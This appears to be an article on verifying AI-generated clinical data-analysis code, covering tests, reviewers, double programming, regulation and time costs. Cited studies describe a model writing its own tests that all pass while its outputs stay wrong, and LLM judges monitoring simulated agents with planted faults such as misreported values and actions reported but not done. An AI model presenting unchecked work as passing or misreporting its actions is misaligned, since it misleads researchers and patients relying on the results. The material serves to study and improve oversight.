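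How far to trust a script that passes the checks depends on both the share of silent errors they catch and the share of correct scripts they wrongly stop. Suppose 18 of 100 scripts contain a silent error, and the checks catch 72% of these and wrongly stop 5% of the correct scripts. About 83 scripts pass, and 5 of them are wrong. The error rate falls from 18% among all scripts to 6% among those that pass, so reviewers still have errors to find.

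### When the assistant writes its own tests

If the same assistant writes both the analysis and the checks, the checks can repeat its errors. An assistant that has interpreted "65 or over" as `age > 65` will probably write a test that expects a 65-year-old to be excluded, and the test will pass.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a large scale in *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 tasks that used retail tables in PySpark, whose DataFrames resemble those of pandas. For each task, the model wrote a plan, a program and tests. In the first set-up, it made no revisions. In the second, it could revise its work after failed tests. In the third, it also received an audit of which requirements its plan, code and tests covered.

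| set-up | own tests passed | output matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| one attempt | 22 of 30 | 0 |
| revision after failed tests | 29 of 30 | 0 |
| revision after an audit | 30 of 30 | 0 |

The zeros overstate the failure because the reference required exact column names and number formats that the request did not always specify. But when Liu and colleagues ignored names, number types and row order, 27 of the 30 audited outputs still differed from the reference. They had tested the comparison program on 57 tables with known answers. It accepted the unchanged and shuffled tables and rejected those with a deleted row, a repeated row, an altered number or an added blank.

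In runs that passed, the model had written no test for about half of the unmet requirements. The rest had tests that could not detect the fault. One program used the wrong price column, but the right and wrong columns gave the same ratios with the sales figures the model had invented. Another inflated monthly sales about 50-fold and passed all 16 of its tests. During one revision, the model introduced a new error by changing an outer join to an inner join, and all 21 tests still passed.

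The study covers one model and non-clinical data, but larger experiments on ordinary software point the same way. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models from 2025 write tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. They then ran each test on both the faulty and the corrected code:

| what the model saw | tests that confirm the bug | tests that catch it |
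|---|---|---|
| the faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| the corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| a description that the model wrote from the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| the faulty code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% |

The description helped only when the code was hidden. Models that reason at length before answering were misled more often than other models, apparently because they understood the faulty code better.

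A clinical team can write its tests from its own analysis plan, which is a better source than a description reconstructed from code. Liu and colleagues recommend writing acceptance tests from the requirements before anyone has seen the program, linking each test to a requirement, and keeping the tests fixed during revision. A person or a fresh model session can write test patients for the plan's boundary cases, and the team can store them in a file that the agent can run but not edit. If the plan is ambiguous, a fresh session may misread it in the same way as the session that wrote the code.

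Asking the assistant to review its own answer is weaker still. Retrying after self-criticism added little in Chen and Arifuzzaman's routine, where the verification step read the submitted answer and checked the format of the files. They suggest running assertions on the data at that step but have not tested this. Their results also indicate that checks comparing a file with its documentation should be written first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 missed mismatches between the two in 36 of 37 cases, but mentioned problems with units almost every time. Rules copied from the data dictionary into a schema would catch some of these mismatches.

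### Showing samples and limiting what the assistant can do

Some systems show the researcher a few rows before and after each step. *Improving Data Preparation for CSV Files with LLMs* (van Renen, Rengert and colleagues, 2026) describes Dataloom, an assistant that proposes a cleaning rule and presents the code, an explanation and a sample that includes both changed and unchanged values where possible. The user then accepts or rejects the rule. Each rule can transform only one column.

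The article describes the design but does not measure whether users catch more errors. It seems likely to help with visible changes, such as "7,2" becoming 72. Choosing the rows matters, because a small random sample will usually miss a rare fault. Pandas can show every distinct change instead:

```python
pairs = pd.DataFrame({"before": df["hba1c"], "after": number})
print(pairs.value_counts(dropna=False))
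```

Better evidence supports restricting the operations an agent can use. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, an agent that can use only eight types of operation, including loading a table, inspecting a column and running a query. The system records the inputs and results of each step and uses them to check the next. If the agent has listed all the values in a country column and found only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects a filter for "United States". It also rejects a join with no rule for pairing rows, the mistake that produced the 25-row table described earlier.

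Across 1,054 general data tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. With its checks, feedback and automatic repairs switched off, RADAR made 377, so this part of the system prevented roughly a quarter of them. Among the results that each system delivered, the kinds of error changed very unevenly:

| kind of silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| wrong transformation, such as a faulty join | 12.4% | 3.7% |
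| wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The system could detect a malformed join from the tables alone, but choosing the wrong records usually breaks no rule that it could check. The clinical errors in the grid differ in the same way. A range check can find an impossible HbA1c value in any study, but checking whether a 65-year-old belongs in the cohort requires this study's plan.

A library of verified functions could supply such definitions, so that the assistant calls `type2_diabetes(df)` instead of writing a new filter each time. The evidence is mixed. A function library helped every model in CodeClinic, but the Bayer agents did as well or better without their specialised query-writing tools. Neither experiment isolates the effect of verification, and a mistake in a shared function would affect every study that used it. The team should therefore test the library with boundary patients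 and planted errors too, and repeat the tests whenever someone changes a definition.

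## Review by people and by other models

An automated check can only compare code with a written rule, while a reviewer can also ask whether the rule suits the clinical question. A plan that wrongly specified "over 65" passed every check in the previous section's grid, but a geriatrician who read it might have objected. "Waiting time" can start at the referral or at the first appointment, and code that calculates either one correctly will pass its tests, so only someone who knows the study's purpose can choose between them.

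### What to read, and in what order

This invented script combines several errors from the earlier sections:

```python
df["hba1c"] = pd.to_numeric(df["hba1c"], errors="coerce")
df = df.merge(meds, on="id")
older = df[df["age"] > 65]
cohort = older[older["diagnosis"].str.startswith("E11")]
print(len(cohort), cohort["hba1c"].mean())
```

The medication table again has three prescriptions for P06 and one each for P02 and P07. Suppose the plan applies the usual entry rules and also excludes anyone on steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar. None of the eight patients takes them, so the correct answer is still 3 patients with a mean HbA1c of 8.7. The script prints 4 patients and a mean of about 7.0, which would be an ordinary result for people whose diabetes is under control.

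| read | compare | fault in this script |
|---|---|---|
| entry rules | each limit and code list with the plan | `> 65` leaves out P02 |
| joins | rows and distinct patients, before and after | P06 appears three times |
| recoding | each placeholder with the data dictionary | P07's zero counts as a measurement |
| exclusions | each exclusion in the plan with a line of code | no line removes patients on steroids |
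| results | the numbers with clinical expectation | the lowest HbA1c is 0 |

The reviewer checks the entry rules first, rather than following the order of the script, because a wrong cohort makes every later number wrong and the script can be sent back without reading further. For exclusions, the reviewer has to start from the plan and look for the matching code, because a forgotten exclusion leaves no faulty line in the script. A missing exclusion for steroid use, for example, doesn't affect the output until the hospital adds a patient who takes steroids.

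Reviewers look at the results last because a plausible number can make them less careful with the code. Writing down the expected range beforehand helps. Tang (2026), in *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results*, describes a script from Claude Code that ran without an error but highlighted the wrong gene on a plot. Tang noticed because a gene that should have been highly active was in the wrong place. A clinical reviewer can use similar controls, for example by checking that almost everyone on insulin has a diabetes diagnosis and that no man has a record of giving birth.

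The Dementia Researcher guide has a similar sequence: getting a second opinion on the plan, testing the code against a known answer, reviewing the script, and then interpreting the output.

*Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs in computational biology* (Auslander, 2026) is stricter, advising researchers to use generated code only if they could have worked out the underlying solution themselves. They should treat the code like a contribution from an anonymous user, verify every line, and test it on inputs with known outputs. They should also choose the statistical test before the analysis, because an assistant makes it easy to try alternatives until one gives a significant result.

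These rules are one scientist's judgement, and many clinicians could not meet the first. A practical compromise is to pair a clinician who knows the question with a colleague who can read pandas code. The February 2026 article *Ten simple rules for building a collaborative coding culture* also assigns lab members with programming experience to verify AI-generated code.

### How well people check generated code

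There is little direct evidence on how many errors researchers find. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers at the University of Michigan and examined logs from ten of them. Eleven said they ran the code and inspected the output. Several read the code line by line, and two described explicit testing. Four relied on the model's own explanation, which is circular unless they compare it with something else.

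Most were confident that they could catch errors, but the logs contained three problems that the researchers had missed at the time:

- One researcher asked for the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The code smoothed the signal over twice the requested window and never merged duplicate events, although a comment in the code implied that it did. The researcher noticed only when O'Brien asked about it.
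- Another asked which of two attention checks to use in an online experiment. ChatGPT chose one for its coding style and error handling, but the two did different things.
- A third asked for a new feature in a camera program. ChatGPT also removed the lines that turned the cameras on, and the researcher found the next day that they had recorded nothing overnight.

All three cases involved at least 40 lines of code, which is a reason to ask an assistant for short functions that a person can review one at a time. The study dates from 2024, and O'Brien could not estimate how often researchers miss errors. As a rough guide, O'Brien cites an experiment by Kabir and colleagues in which programmers missed the incorrect parts of 39% of ChatGPT's answers to questions from a programming forum. Reviewing a clinical script is a different task, so the rate could be higher or lower. The trial of BioDSBench's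 assistant with five medical researchers doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors either, because automated tests caught errors for them.

O'Brien proposes measuring detection with code that contains known errors, and a team can run a small version itself. The team could take 40 correct scripts, plant one silent error in each of 20, and record which errors its reviewers find, what they wrongly flag and how many minutes they take. The 20 unchanged scripts are necessary because a reviewer who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Even if the reviewers found all 20 errors, their true miss rate could be as high as 13.9%, by the earlier formula for tests with no failures.

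Two people who review the same scripts separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second found 8 of the first's 12, or two thirds. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, there are about 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15 in total. Together they found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of error.

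### Independent double programming

In clinical trials, statisticians often guard against such oversights with double programming, comparing the outputs of two programs that different people wrote from the same plan. This roughly doubles the programming time, and resolving any differences adds more time.

Trial teams need to decide how thoroughly to check each program. Gamble et al. (2023), in *Determining a risk proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, sort trial programs into six categories: randomisation lists, data exploration, data cleaning, derived variables, data monitoring, and interim or final analyses. They match the checking to the impact and likelihood of an error. They also consider whether the team can specify the program fully in advance, use it repeatedly and reproduce its results.

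By these criteria, exploratory plots are poor candidates for double programming, because they rarely have an exact specification for a second programmer to follow. The code that selects the cohort is a good candidate because its specification should be precise, an error in it affects every result, and it is often short.

Double programming is weakest when both programmers make the same mistake. Suppose each gets 10% of programs wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of programs, and even then their outputs will usually differ. But if an unclear plan misleads both in the same way in 4% of programs, their wrong outputs will match, and comparing them will miss about four in ten of each programmer's errors.

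Two sessions of the same model can share even more mistakes, like the boundary error that recurred across the Moorfields sessions. It is safer for a person to write the cohort selection from the plan, without seeing the assistant's code, and then compare the patients that the two versions select. A clinician should read the plan before either is written, since an ambiguous sentence could still mislead both the person and the assistant.

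### What regulators and journals require

The International Council for Harmonisation's good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), is the main international standard for conducting trials. It has a separate section on statistical programming and data analysis (ICH, 2025). According to SelectScience's *International Council for Harmonization updates Good Clinical Practice guideline*, it requires documented quality control of statistical programming and a traceable analysis. In *Data governance*, Bregnhoj reproduces for the European Medicines Agency the guideline's principle that computerised systems should be "fit for purpose", with validation in proportion to risk where appropriate. None of these requirements depends on who wrote the program, so a trial team should document its checks of an assistant's code as it would for a statistician's.

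In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence for decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company defines what it uses the model for, then assesses the risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. By that logic, an assistant that writes a trial's main analysis poses less risk if a statistician programs the same analysis independently.

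Most studies of existing patient records are not regulated trials, so the relevant rules come from journals and professional societies. The International Society for Computational Biology allows LLMs to help write code but holds the human responsible for it. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals' disclosure rules cover whether an author used AI but not which decisions it influenced, and recommends keeping a short record of those decisions during the work.

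A decision record would be useful for preprocessing. Readers who see only the statement "we used Claude to write the code" cannot tell that the assistant decided to keep patients without a recorded age. One line in the record could state the choice, the number of patients affected, and who approved it.

### Models as reviewers

A second model can review a script much faster than a person can. Auslander recommends using models as additional code reviewers that point out possible bugs and suggest unusual cases to test. Once people have finished their own review, a model can also compare the code with the methods described in the manuscript. A person has to verify the model's output in both cases.

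Early results on finding bugs were poor. *Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSDBench, a test with 741 data-science scripts that contain one bug and 376 that contain several. The models had to identify the line that caused each problem without running the code. On the full test, the best scores were 48.3% for scripts with one bug (DeepSeek-V3) and 21.4% for scripts with several (Qwen2.5-72B).

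The drop may result from the scoring, which appears to give credit only if a model identifies every bug, rather than from several bugs confusing the model. Under that rule, a model with a 48% chance of finding each bug would find all three in a script only 11% of the time. It therefore makes sense to repeat a model review after each round of corrections. DSDBench is weak evidence about silent errors because every bug in it stops the program. It also doesn't measure false alarms, since every script contains a bug, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

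*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests whether LLM judges catch errors that can leave a normal-looking result. The agents being judged look up test results and place orders in simulated health records, but don't write analysis code. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 altered copies, each with one planted fault, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six open-weight models then judged each run separately.

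A judge that flags every run catches every fault but is useless. Ghafouri therefore subtracted the share of correct runs that the judges flagged from the share of their faulty copies that they flagged. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the judges could not tell the two apart. These are the average scores for faults that left the agent's final answer unchanged:

| what the judges saw | score | correct runs flagged |
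|---|---|---|
| the task and the final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 39% |
| also the data the agent received | 0.81 | 7% |
| also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

Showing the judges the data made a large difference, but showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result. For faults in which the agent misreported a value from the record, the reasoning lowered the score by 0.18. Changing the judges' instructions, for example by adding a safety checklist, altered scores by at most 0.10. The reflection prompts in EPITRAP had similarly small effects. For pandas code, these results suggest that a model reviewer should get the plan, the data dictionary, the script and a log of row counts, but not the assistant's explanation. The data agreement may limit what the log can contain.

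Ghafouri also compared the judges with a program that applied fixed rules to the full record:

| planted fault | caught by rules | caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| tenfold dose error | 100% | 100% |
| wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| ignored test result | 100% | 85% |
| skipped blood test | 100% | 95% |
| misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| action reported but not done | 100% | 90% |
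| wrong clinical code | 0% | 100% |
| all faults | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the faults. For seven of the eight kinds of fault, they caught every case, but they missed about a dozen of the 60 misreported values. In 9 of the 40 explanations that Ghafouri examined, the judge identified the contradiction between the value and the record but still classified the run as safe.

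The 97% is probably higher than a hospital team would achieve. Ghafouri designed both the rules and the faults, and each faulty run had only one fault. The rules also could not raise a false alarm, because only runs that had passed them counted as correct. Adding more judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. A group of six scored 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single model. A medical version of one model did worse than the general version and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

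The value of a warning also depends on how common errors are. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right, compared with 63% if 5% were. By the same arithmetic, about 88% would be right if 18% of scripts contained an error, as in the previous section's example. Model review is therefore most efficient on new code, before other checks have removed most of the errors.

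Asking a model to verify its own answer can introduce errors. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, Rosidi (2026) asked a model to check everything in its own answers about business data. One review corrected a wrong row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards, and another replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This small trial does not show how often such failures occur, but it illustrates why correcting one error does not prove that the rest of an answer is right.

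### When checking costs more than it saves

According to Dementia Researcher, an assistant can reduce days of coding to an afternoon. Wu and colleagues argue that checking offsets much of the time saved. Neither gives timings, so a team has to estimate the balance from its own work. An assistant saves time if

checking time < time to write by hand − time with the assistant − expected repair time

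The expected repair time is the chance of an error multiplied by the time needed to fix it. We assume that one script in five needs a repair, which takes 10 minutes for a plot and 60 minutes for a cohort.

| task and reviewer | assistant | checking | repair | total | by hand | saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple plot | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| cohort, experienced reviewer | 30 | 90 | 12 | 132 | 240 | 108 |
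| cohort, reviewer new to pandas | 30 | 240 | 12 | 282 | 240 | −42 |
| cohort, with double programming | 30 | 270 | 12 | 312 | 240 | −72 |

For the cohort, the assistant saves time if checking takes less than 198 minutes. The experienced reviewer takes much less than that, but the newcomer takes longer. The last row is biased against the assistant because it compares double-programmed code with handwritten code that only its author has tested. If the team would double-program the cohort anyway, doing it all by hand would take at least 510 minutes, and the assistant would save more than three hours.

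These calculations assume that the reviewer finds every error. Suppose instead that reviewers miss 39%, the rate in Kabir and colleagues' experiment, so that 7.8% of the assistant's cohorts are still wrong at publication, and that correcting a published paper takes 40 hours. If 5% of handwritten cohorts would also have been wrong, the assistant raises the error rate by 2.8 percentage points, which adds an average of 67 minutes of corrections per study. The experienced reviewer's saving then falls from 108 minutes to about 41. If only 2% of handwritten cohorts would have been wrong, the extra corrections take 139 minutes, and the assistant adds more work than it saves. These estimates exclude the harm to patients if doctors act on a wrong result.

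A careful code review is easier to justify for a script that a hospital runs on new data every month than for one written for a single cohort, because the same review then supports many analyses. Each monthly run still needs automated checks and a shorter review to catch changes in the data.
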